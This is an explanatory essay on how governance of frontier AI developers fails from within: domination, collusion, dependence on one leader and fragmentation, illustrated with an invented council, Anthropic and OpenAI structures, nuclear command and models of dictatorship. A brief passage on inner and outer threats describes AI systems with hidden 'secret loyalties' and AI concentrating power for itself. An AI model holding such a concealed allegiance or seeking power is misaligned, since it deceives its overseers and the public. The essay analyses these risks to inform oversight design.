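# How the governance of advanced AI can fail from within: dominant leaders, collusion, dependence on one person, and fragmentation

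## What it means for AI governance to fail from within

A few companies develop the most capable AI systems, and in each of them a handful of people decide what to train, what to release and when to stop. Company law, charters and internal policies limit what those people can do. AI governance fails from within when a company's own office-holders defeat these limits, or when the limits are so badly designed that honest office-holders cause the same damage by accident.

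In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who can say no when the head of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wants to go ahead. He was writing in the week of November 2026 when the company first sold shares to the public. An independent trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders control most other shareholder votes. But Stokel-Walker did not find a clear answer in the company's prospectus about who has the last word on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

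In most industries, a failure of this kind mainly hurts investors. If a chief executive ignores the board and ruins a furniture company, the shareholders lose money and customers buy from other firms. An unchecked decision about advanced AI can do much wider harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He has an interest in people believing that about his product, but he also made a claim in the essay that goes against his interest. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, know best how to use the most advanced models and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He also described the money, trillions of dollars a year, as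 a trap that makes restraint very difficult. A leader in this industry therefore has unusually strong reasons to override an objection, and some of the resulting mistakes would be permanent, because nobody can recall a model once other people hold copies of it.

### Some terms from company law

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a corporation's board of directors selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive (CEO), and those leaders hire and manage everyone else.

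Shareholders normally elect the directors, with one vote for each share. Some companies also issue shares with extra votes, which let a small group keep control after it has sold most of the company. In Anthropic's unusual version, a single "Class F" share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the shares on offer to the public together carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven co-founders decide by majority how to use that share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasted this with SpaceX, whose share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk alone.

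A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law weigh more than profit. Anthropic is one, and according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, its board must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's commercial company is also a public benefit corporation. A board can strike that balance in many ways, so the legal form alone rules out few decisions.

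Economists call a person who acts on someone else's behalf an agent, and that other person the principal. (AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, are a separate matter.) The CEO is the board's agent, and the board is, roughly, the shareholders' agent. Agents tend to know more than their principals and to want somewhat different things, and much of corporate governance is an attempt to deal with this. A public benefit corporation has a further problem, because the public it is supposed to benefit has no vote. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to fill this gap with a mission guardian, a body with the power to put the company's stated purpose above investors' interests. OpenAI's guardian is a non-profit foundation, and Anthropic's is a trust whose members have been given the power to elect, in time, a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023),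 written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains this arrangement.

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains the most advanced models of its day. OpenAI defines a frontier model by its danger as well as its ability, as one that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" (MediaNama, *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models*, 2023). California and the European Union now have rules for these developers, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet them.

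### Five powers, at three levels

A governing structure is the set of people and rules that determine who may decide, appoint and remove people, inspect, and halt. Deciding means choosing what the organisation trains and releases. Inspecting means seeing the evidence behind a decision without needing the decider's permission, and halting means stopping something the decider has already approved. Organisations often give these powers to different people, and one power can be worth little without the others. For example, a board that may halt any release won't stop a dangerous one if nobody tells it about the danger.

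At the company level, for example, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gives the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, the final say on every release, including whether to accept the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes recommendations, but the CEO or designee appoints its members and chair and can decide without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

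The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, as Stokel-Walker describes, and the board can dismiss the CEO, as it did in November 2023, though he was back four days later. A memorandum with California's attorney general also lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI had announced in its *Update on safety and security practices* that this committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter now sits only on the foundation's board, so at least the committee's head is not also a director of the company it oversees.

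Some of this may soon be out of date. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

All of these arrangements concern formal authority, the legal right to decide. Real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right, and outsiders have trouble seeing it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little.

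*Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional state programme in which real authority drifts away from formal authority. The US government merges the country's AI development into "Project Fortress" under an Oversight Council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex, holds only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers, and over some years it comes to control what the other six members know. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, economic models from the council forecast collapse and the proposal fails. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows how a minority could run such a body without breaking a voting rule, by gaining control of the power to inspect.

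In a real state programme, a head of government or a minister would probably appoint and remove the director, a legislature would inspect the programme and control its funding, and a court might be able to halt it. A state can also have the power to halt private developers. Amodei has called for this, writing that releases that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). That would let someone outside the company stop a release, but it would also raise the question of who can overrule the officials. 80,000 Hours says that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to grab power and easier for government officials to do so.

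Some people also call for a single international project with governments as its members, which would divide the five powers by country. Each government would presumably appoint its own delegates, and the other governments could not remove them. Inspectors would need permission to enter. The country hosting the data centres could cut off their electricity, or refuse to, regardless of the treaty's terms.

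### A council of seven, and four ways to defeat it

A simple invented body makes the failures easier to compare. Imagine a council of seven members, each with one vote, which must approve the training and the release of every powerful AI system that an organisation builds. Its approval threshold, the number of votes it needs before it may act, is four. One member chairs the council and runs the organisation from day to day. The council could sit in a company, a ministry or a treaty body. (Anthropic happens to have a board of seven and a founders' company of seven; the invented council is a model of neither.)

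**Domination** means that one leader can act against the others' will, and the others can no longer stop or remove that leader. For example, a council votes six to one against a release, but the chair orders it anyway, the staff obey, and the six no longer have any way to dismiss the chair.

**Collusion** is a secret agreement among office-holders whom the structure relies on to act independently of each other. For example, three members might promise the chair their votes in exchange for favours, then sit through the debate as if they were weighing the evidence, leaving no sign of the deal in the minutes.

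**Single-leader failure** is harm that occurs because one person on whom decisions depend makes an error, is incapacitated or coerced, or is no longer there, whether or not that person seeks power. For example, if only the chair can order a shutdown and the chair is unconscious in hospital, nobody can shut down a system that needs it. The chair might also misread a test result that nobody else sees, or give in to a blackmailer.

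**Fragmentation** occurs when authority is split so finely that nobody can take a needed action, or that any one holder can take a harmful action alone. If the threshold for a decision rises to all seven members, each has a veto, and one stubborn member can block an urgent repair. If instead each of the seven can release a model alone, the most reckless member can decide for all of them that it will be released.

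Two questions do most of the work of telling these apart.

| Failure | Is anyone acting in bad faith? | Is authority divided too little or too much? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Often, though not by definition | Too little |
| Collusion | Yes, since the members conceal the agreement | Enough on paper, too little in fact |
| Single-leader failure | Not on the leader's part, as a rule | Too little |
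| Fragmentation | Not necessarily | Too much |

The questions do not clearly separate domination from single-leader failure when the leader means well. Domination depends on whether the others could stop the leader. If six members can dismiss the chair tomorrow morning, nobody dominates the council, but the chair can still make a ruinous mistake tonight. A chair whom nobody can remove dominates the council even if years pass without a mishap.

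The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. A deputy and a second signatory protect the council if its chair has a stroke, but they don't prevent domination if the chair picks the deputy and can sack the second signatory. The natural remedy for fragmentation, putting authority into fewer hands, makes the other failures more likely.

### Borderline cases

A founder who holds every vote is dominant under the definition above, even if they listen to everyone and have never overruled a safety objection. The definition concerns what the others could do if they disagreed, and they could do nothing. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* treats power in the same way. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, it defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others, and a founder can have that ability without ever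 using it.

A governance structure that works only under its first leader has a defect, even if that leader never does any harm. "Domination" seems a harsh word for a founder who behaves well, and this one may decide better than any committee would. But other people have no assurance that the good behaviour will last. 80,000 Hours argues that leaders who start out with good intentions have no incentive to keep serving other people once their own power is secure. Founders also leave, and someone else inherits their votes. Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the co-founders have gone and their special share has lapsed.

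A board whose members always agree because they sincerely think alike is harder to classify. The members have hidden nothing, so they have not colluded, and none of them dominates. Yet the structure depends on seven separate judgements, and the members provide something closer to one. Suppose each of the council's seven members has a 70% chance of judging a release correctly. If they err independently, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If they always think alike, the figure stays at 70%. Of the four failures, this is closest to single-leader failure, with a shared outlook in place of the single person, but it does not quite fit the definition. Widening the definition of collusion to include it would wrongly imply that honest members had conspired.

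Outsiders have difficulty telling shared conviction from a secret bargain, since a run of unanimous votes fits both equally well. Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed united since; The Straits Times calls them close-knit, and two of them are brother and sister. None of this is evidence of collusion, but it probably means their seven votes protect less well against a shared mistake than the votes of seven strangers would.

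### Inner and outer threats

An inner threat is one that could defeat the governance structure through people who hold office in it. Rivals who race ahead, thieves who steal a model and AI systems that act on their own are outer threats. Blackmail begins outside, but it is an inner threat because it works through an office-holder and an internal rule, such as requiring a second signature, can weaken it.

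AI systems further blur the line between inner and outer threats. A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated purpose. The threat is inner if an executive plants the loyalty and outer if a foreign hacker does, but the two systems might behave identically. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is no clear distinction between people who use AI to concentrate power and AI systems that concentrate it for themselves.

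Most writing on the subject uses the broader idea of power concentration, in which control moves into fewer hands. Domination by one person is the most extreme case. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions, all of which must hold: (1) AI enables one actor or a small group to gain economic, political, military or ideological power; (2) they use it to "severely disempower a majority of people"; and (3) the disempowerment becomes entrenched and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

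Much of this has nothing to do with office-holders who defeat their own organisation's rules. Stead and Hobbs include a country whose economy far outgrows everyone else's, workers who lose their bargaining power to automation, and mass surveillance by a state. They also point to hardware, where Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A company could reach such a dominant position while all its internal checks worked and its board approved each step.

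The definition is also narrower than the idea of an inner threat. Domination and collusion inside a leading developer could lead to what Stead and Hobbs describe, and they list AI-enabled coups among the routes. But a council that cannot agree to shut down a faulty system, or a tired chair who approves a dangerous one by mistake, can do great harm without giving anyone power.

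## When everything depends on one leader

An honest, able and well-liked chair can still do great harm if everything depends on that one person. OpenAI's release decisions already work roughly this way, though its board can reverse them. Suppose, for example, that the council of seven lets its chair decide alone and keeps the other six members as advisers.

### How a lone chair can fail

Most obviously, the chair can be wrong. The chair might misread a test result or trust a reassuring summary, then approve a model that all six advisers would have voted down. Their objections are only advice, whereas under majority rule the chair would have had to persuade three of them first.

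A sudden illness leaves nobody able to approve or halt anything until the chair recovers. A slow decline is harder to deal with, because the chair goes on signing decisions and may be the last to notice the problem. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of the US president's control over nuclear weapons for the Federation of American Scientists, mentions several presidents whose fitness people have questioned. Kennedy took strong pain medication, Nixon drank heavily and behaved erratically before he resigned, and Reagan received a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office. (The diagnosis doesn't show that Reagan was impaired while he was president, but it does show how hard the question is for outsiders to settle.)

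The chair might also give in to threats. Suppose a blackmailer wants a model released and has a 5% chance of succeeding with any given member, independently of the others. If the chair decides alone, the blackmailer succeeds 1 time in 20. If the blackmailer has to coerce four of the seven members, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. In practice majority rule protects the council less than this, because some members may favour the release anyway, and if three do, the blackmailer needs to coerce only one more.

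A conflict of interest pushes the chair's errors in one direction. A chair who owns part of a supplier may sincerely believe that its product is the best available, and will tend to overrate it every time the supplier bids for a contract. The other six members' votes dilute this bias, unless they own shares in the supplier too.

Finally, the chair may die without a successor. The six advisers can still give advice, but none of them has the authority to decide. In an emergency, the staff then have no good option, because they must either wait while the council argues about who is in charge or obey whoever sounds most confident.

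### What the other six votes are worth

Part of the case for letting the other six vote is mathematical. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. He made two assumptions:

1. Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
2. The voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them has made a mistake tells you nothing about the others.

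If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more often you toss it, the more likely most tosses are to come up right.

Suppose each council member judges releases correctly 80% of the time. A chair who decides alone is wrong once in five decisions. If seven members vote independently, exactly four are right 11.5% of the time, exactly five 27.5%, exactly six 36.7%, and all seven 21.0%. The majority is right in each of these cases, so the council is right 96.7% of the time and makes about one mistake in thirty decisions.

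A lone chair could get the same benefit by polling the advisers and following the majority. But the chair does not have to do this, and one who feels certain will probably see little point in asking. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so it does not help when members agree about what a model can do but disagree about how much risk the public should bear.

### Seven votes and one briefing

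The council's accuracy depends on its members judging independently. Suppose that half the time all seven follow the same briefing, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half they judge independently. The majority is then right in 80% of the first group of cases and 96.7% of the second, or 88.3% overall. Its error rate rises from 3.3% to 11.7%, which removes about half the benefit of having seven members instead of one. Adding members hardly helps, because half of the decisions would still be only as good as the briefing. Even a council of thousands could not do better than 90%.

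Secret ballots don't solve this, because they only stop members from copying each other's votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes that don't influence each other can still go wrong together because they have common causes. The members may have read the same evidence, learned the same methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room.

A misleading briefing can even make a council of seven less reliable than one member chosen at random. If each member, thinking separately, has only a 30% chance of seeing through the evidence, the majority will be right just 12.6% of the time. Setting the shared evidence aside and treating what remains of the members' judgements as independent is therefore not enough to justify Condorcet's optimistic conclusion, because some bodies of evidence will leave members wrong more often than right. For this reason, the encyclopedia's entry rejects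 the idea that very large groups become infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to judge better than smaller ones.

Advice from AI models could make the problem much worse. If each of the seven members privately consults a separate copy of one model about a release, every copy will have the same gaps in its knowledge because they all had the same training. The members might still feel that they have gathered seven opinions. Seven conversations would tend to average out random variation between the answers, but not a shared bias. Using models from different companies should help, but only as far as those models make different mistakes. A council could check this by testing each model on past cases with known outcomes and counting how often the models are wrong together.

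### Does the person in charge make much difference?

Dependence on one leader is a serious weakness only if leaders have much effect on what their organisations achieve. That effect is difficult to measure, because countries and companies often change leaders in response to events such as a recession or a bad year. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents, at moments that presumably had nothing to do with the economy. It compares growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

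Economic growth changed more across these deaths than chance would produce, with a variance 31% higher. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than the average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. When they moved the dates back five years as a check, the effect vanished. Growth did not rise or fall on average, because some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

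The effect came from autocracies, where a standard deviation was worth about 2.1 points, and was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, as one would expect if institutions limit how much depends on the leader. Democratic leaders may still matter, though, because the method would also miss an effect if each leader resembled the last.

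In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to work out which individual leaders had been good or bad for economic growth, and found a statistically significant contribution for only a few of them. If economists with decades of data can rarely tell whether a particular leader is exceptional, a board probably can't either. This weakens the argument, often made for concentrating authority, that the leader in question is exceptional, though that may be true.

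There is similar evidence for companies. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the hospital records of chief executives with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. A chief executive's ten-day stay in hospital reduced the firm's operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Because a failing company might make its chief executive ill, they repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and the result held. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital. The effect of a chief executive's stay was large in family firms and in firms with no board. They conclude that firms should have contingency plans for losing their chief executive.

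Losing a chief executive can also be good for a company. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) found in *Good and Bad CEOs* that many chief executives reduce shareholder value, and that it tends to rise when old ones die. Depending on one person is therefore also risky while that person stays.

These studies all measure money, and none covers a company that could release something dangerous and irreversible. Firms without boards also differ from other firms in many ways, so the lack of a board may not be why the chief executive's absence costs them so much. Still, the Danish firms and the autocracies show a similar pattern.

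### The nuclear launch order

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress. This is a hard case for the view that a dangerous decision should always need a second person's approval.

The main argument for letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is speed. A long-range missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Detecting the attack and transmitting the order take up some of that time, which leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the facts and decide. If the law also required the defence secretary's consent, an enemy could prevent a response by killing the defence secretary first. The two officials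 might also disagree. An enemy who knew about either weakness might find a surprise attack more tempting.

Knight-Boyle adds two more objections to a second key. It would give an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief, which may be unconstitutional. And the defence secretary, the obvious candidate to hold it, owes the job to the president and is unlikely to be much of a check. These objections are in tension, because a veto the defence secretary would never use does little constitutional harm, though it also does little to restrain the president.

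The military's two-person rule prevents a launch that the president has not ordered, but it does not protect against a bad order from the president. The rule requires several people at the bottom of the chain of command to act together. A submarine launch reportedly takes four officers. Land-based missiles are in squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two, and both officers in a crew must turn their keys at the same time to cast a vote for launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would fly even if the other three crews refused. The crews can confirm that an order is authentic by comparing its codes with codes from a safe, but they cannot judge whether it is justified, because they sit in underground bunkers with almost no information about why the president gave it.

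This was largely intended. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, sole authority was partly meant to stop rogue commanders from launching weapons on their own. In the terms used for the council of seven, sole authority removed one kind of fragmentation, in which any holder can do harm alone, by making everything depend on a single holder.

Senior officers can do more. General Robert Kehler, who once led the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would want to know why if a president asked for a strike out of the blue, and that officers must refuse an illegal order. This protects best against an unexplained order in peacetime, which is the least likely case. In a war, a president could make a legal argument for many strikes that would still be terrible mistakes. Greg Weaver, another former official with experience of the system,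 said that there isn't much protection against a president who is "erratic in a war".

The argument from speed also has limits. It applies only when missiles are already on their way, but the president can also order a first strike, when there may be hours or days to consult. Even under attack, the submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate later. Acting quickly is also dangerous because warnings can be false. The security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed requiring the defence secretary and the attorney general to certify an order, except when the country is under attack. Critics reply that officials would then argue about whether the exception applied, at the worst possible time. Knight-Boyle finds serious drawbacks in every reform and concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control the weapons, which she treats as an argument for abolishing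 them.

Few decisions about AI are as urgent as whether to launch nuclear weapons under attack. A company can usually delay a release for a week, though it will lose some money and prestige. But a system that is already doing damage may have to be halted within minutes. The case for letting one person act is much stronger then, especially since a mistaken halt is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release.

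### Deputies and successors

The simplest protection against losing a leader is a deputy with the legal right to take over, but Harry Truman's experience shows that the deputy also needs to know about the leader's plans. As vice-president, Truman knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the atomic bomb. He became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945 and received a full briefing on 25 April, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima. Knight-Boyle points out that the memo he read treated the use of the bomb, and its use against Japan, as settled. Truman could have stopped the bombing, but he had inherited the plan from people who knew far more about it than he did.

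A deputy therefore needs to see the same information as the leader before anything goes wrong. The council could test this easily by having its chair take two weeks' holiday without a phone. If nobody can halt a system while the chair is away, the council will have found the problem before an emergency.

A deputy chosen by the chair will often share the chair's outlook and advisers, so having one ensures that someone can decide but doesn't make the decision any better. If either person can act alone, a blackmailer also has two targets instead of one.

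### Who decides that the leader is unfit?

Incapacity is harder to verify than death, and somebody must have the authority to declare it. The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution lets a president hand over power voluntarily, for example before an operation. It also lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice-president then takes over at once. If the president disputes this, the vice-president and a cabinet majority have four days to repeat their declaration. If they do, Congress has up to three weeks to decide, and the president returns to power unless two-thirds of both houses vote against it.

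The amendment does not define inability, and most of the people who must act first owe their jobs to the president. Its process is also far too slow for a decision about launching nuclear weapons. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes, which still contained the card that identified him to the nuclear command. The FBI later found the card in a bin there.

Without a usable procedure, officials improvise. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about Nixon that he told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before acting on a nuclear order. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, asked officers to call him in similar circumstances. Both men may have been right to worry, but this kind of safeguard depends on people breaking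 the rules at the right time, because, as Knight-Boyle notes, the officers below them had no duty to comply.

A company or council can write its procedure in advance, but it has to decide how easy suspending the chair should be. If three of six members can suspend the chair on suspicion of illness, rivals will be tempted to claim illness to remove the chair. Requiring all six to agree would let one ally of the chair block a suspension that is needed. An independent doctor's assessment and a short, automatic time limit on any suspension would reduce both problems, though neither would help if the chair is healthy but making bad decisions.

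### Sam Altman's outside investments

The usual safeguards against conflicts of interest are for leaders to disclose their investments and recuse themselves from decisions that affect them. A chair who decides alone can recuse themselves only if the rules name someone else to decide. OpenAI's board can decide in place of its chief executive, Sam Altman, whose investments have tested this arrangement.

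Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI and received a salary of $66,000 in 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Mint carried in April 2026. This removes one temptation to put the share price before OpenAI's mission. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported that his response to a possible drop in the price was "then it falls". But Altman has also invested in hundreds of start-ups, some of which do business with OpenAI, so he can profit from its choice of partners. By contrast, boards of listed companies usually try to pay chief executives in shares and bar them from large outside stakes.

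The best-documented case is Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021. According to Mint, whose account relies partly on unnamed sources, he proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a funding round that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. Some employees doubted the technology would work, and some avoided the online channel for discussing the deal because they feared their comments might end up in court. OpenAI refused to invest but agreed to a contract for the right to buy electricity from Helion. Helion has since cited the contract when raising money from others.

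In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer produced a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion, including $1.7 billion in Helion, according to *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian report by Investor.bg that draws on Reuters. Altman denied enriching himself improperly. He testified that he had recused himself on both sides of a 2024 Helion deal and had not signed it. He also held shares in Reddit, and said of a deal with that company that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms.

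OpenAI has publicly responded mostly by defending Altman himself. Its board chair, Bret Taylor, told the *Journal* that he sees daily why Altman is "so uniquely qualified" to lead the company. After Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, a new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and adopted a stronger policy on them, but it has never published the details.

OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is evidence that the company can turn its chief executive down. It also shows the limits of recusal. A leader who leaves the room for the vote may have put the item on the agenda, and the people who assess it still work for that leader. Recusal inside OpenAI also doesn't cover Altman's dealings elsewhere. Mint reports that he asked SoftBank, a Japanese investor, to back Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank might have liked Helion on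 its merits, but it had an obvious reason to keep Altman happy. A published conflict policy would at least let outsiders judge whether the board had considered such conflicts.

### Making someone disagree

A register of interests doesn't reveal ordinary misjudgement. One way to catch it is mandatory dissent, a rule that somebody must argue against a decision before the leader can make it. On the council, each of the six advisers might have to write down a verdict before hearing the chair's, and one might have to argue for refusal whatever their own view.

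Writing verdicts before discussion matters because discussion makes people's judgements depend on each other, and Condorcet's theorem assumes they are independent. Writing first will help little if all six work from the same briefing. At least one of them should have separate advisers and direct access to the test results, so that this person has some chance of making a different mistake from the others.

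An adviser whose job is to object can easily become a formality. People learn to discount objections that someone was required to make, and a chair who picks the objector can pick a weak one. A chair who decides alone can also read an excellent memo against a release and approve the release anyway. The memo may be useful mainly because the chair knows that other people will read it if the release goes badly.

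## How one leader comes to dominate the others

A chair who approves a model over the written objections of six members still has reason to be careful if those members can promptly dismiss the chair. A leader can escape that threat by seizing power openly, but can also do so through a series of gains that each seem too small to fight over.

### How a threat wears out

The political scientist Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, built a mathematical model of this process. He was writing about dictatorships, where no court will enforce a bargain between a ruler and his allies, so the allies have to protect their share of power with a threat of force. The argument has four steps:

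1. The ruler governs with allies, such as generals and party bosses, who could overthrow him.
2. His position gives him chances to take more than his agreed share of power. The allies try to deter him by threatening a coup.
3. They see his moves only imperfectly, and a failed coup would ruin them, so they don't attempt one on a weak suspicion. Small gains go unpunished.
4. Each gain makes a future coup less likely to succeed. After enough of them the threat is empty, and the allies would not rebel even if they could see everything.

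Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the threat still works and established once it doesn't.

The seven council members vote rather than use military force, but they face a similar choice. Suppose each of the six members other than the chair values a real share in decisions at 100 points. Removing the chair would be disruptive, so a successful attempt leaves each with 90. If the attempt fails, they lose their seats and get nothing. If they do nothing and the chair comes to dominate, they keep their titles and salaries, which are worth 20.

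At first, an attempt has an 80% chance of success and is worth 72 points on average. Doing nothing is also worth 72 if the members think there is a 35% chance that the chair is grabbing power, so they should act only if their suspicion is stronger than that. As the chair gains allies, they need to be surer:

| Chance that an attempt to remove the chair succeeds | How sure the members must be before they act |
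|---|---|
| 80% | 35% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 20% | They would not act even if they were certain |

A patient chair who wants to dominate the other members only has to keep their suspicion below the level at which they would dismiss the chair, and that level keeps rising. Members who foresee this could act sooner, but if they dismissed every chair they thought 30% likely to be seeking dominance, they would be wrong about seven in ten.

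Insiders often remove dictators. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved overt violence. Of the 303 dictators in Svolik's data who lost power by unconstitutional means, insiders removed 205 (68%) in coups, while popular uprisings removed only about one in ten. These figures support the model's premise that a ruler has most to fear from his allies. They are weaker evidence of how often rulers gradually escape their allies' control, since a list of removals doesn't record gains in power that nobody noticed.

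Stalin is the obvious example of a ruler who did escape. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) describes how Stalin began as a minor figure among better-known revolutionaries, gradually defeated his rivals in the leadership, and eventually brought the main Soviet institutions under his control. His post as the party's general secretary, which many of his colleagues had regarded as clerical, gave him a large say over appointments.

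### Why the others may not unite

Strength alone doesn't make a leader safe. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others in which any group of members with more power than the rest can throw the rest out. If four members have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power, the strongest can beat any two of the others, but the three together have 12 units and can expel him. They are then safe from each other. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join.

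If a fifth member with 20 units joins, the other four have 22 between them and could expel him if they trusted each other. But the member with 10 won't help, because the other three would expel him next, so the strongest member is safe. Acemoglu and his co-authors compared the member with 10 units to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whom his colleagues eliminated after Stalin's death. Stalin corresponds to the member with 20.

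A deputy chair might be in Beria's position on the council. The other members need the deputy's support to remove the chair, but they may want to remove the deputy next. A bigger council would not necessarily be braver, because each member could hope that someone else would take the risk.

### Who knows enough to decide

A chair can also gain control without frightening anyone. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained how the formal right to make a decision can differ from real control over it, depending on who has the relevant information. Suppose a boss has the right to choose among several projects, most of them bad. A boss who has studied the projects can choose well. A boss who hasn't is better off accepting an informed subordinate's recommendation than guessing, provided the two want roughly similar things. The subordinate then effectively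 makes the decision, even though the boss formally approves it.

If the council's other members have time to investigate only one proposal in five, and the chair's staff investigate them all, the chair in effect decides the other four. Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior, urgent decisions, and more than one superior. A part-time council that oversees an AI developer could easily meet all three. Its members have other jobs, a competitor's upcoming release may force quick decisions, and each of the six may assume that another has checked the proposal.

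This is partly good. Aghion and Tirole argue that giving subordinates more real authority reduces a superior's control but increases the subordinates' initiative. A council that reinvestigated everything would probably receive worse proposals, because its staff would have less reason to work hard on them.

The chair can use real authority to acquire formal authority. Suppose the chair reports that three releases were late because the council could not meet in time, and proposes that the chair alone should approve "routine" releases. The report is accurate, but the members have no separate account of what caused the delays, so they don't ask whether meeting sooner would have solved the problem. They agree, and the chair gains the legal right to approve routine releases, along with the power to decide which releases are routine. Formal authority can also produce real authority. A chair with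 the right to hire the people who write the briefings has a large influence on what the members know when they next vote.

### Other ways to gain ground

Appointments are the most direct route to a majority. If the chair fills each vacant seat, three vacancies are enough, because the chair and three loyal appointees have four of the seven votes. At one vacancy a year, this takes three years, and it can happen even if every appointee is well qualified.

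Whoever controls the agenda can decide a vote without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the council must choose among releasing a model to everyone now, releasing it only to selected customers, and delaying it. Three members rank the options in that order. Two think a limited release is best and an immediate one worst. The last two prefer a delay and rank a limited release last because they dislike privileged access. If the council compares the options in pairs, immediate release beats limited release by five votes to two, limited release beats delay by five to two, and delay beats immediate release by four to three.

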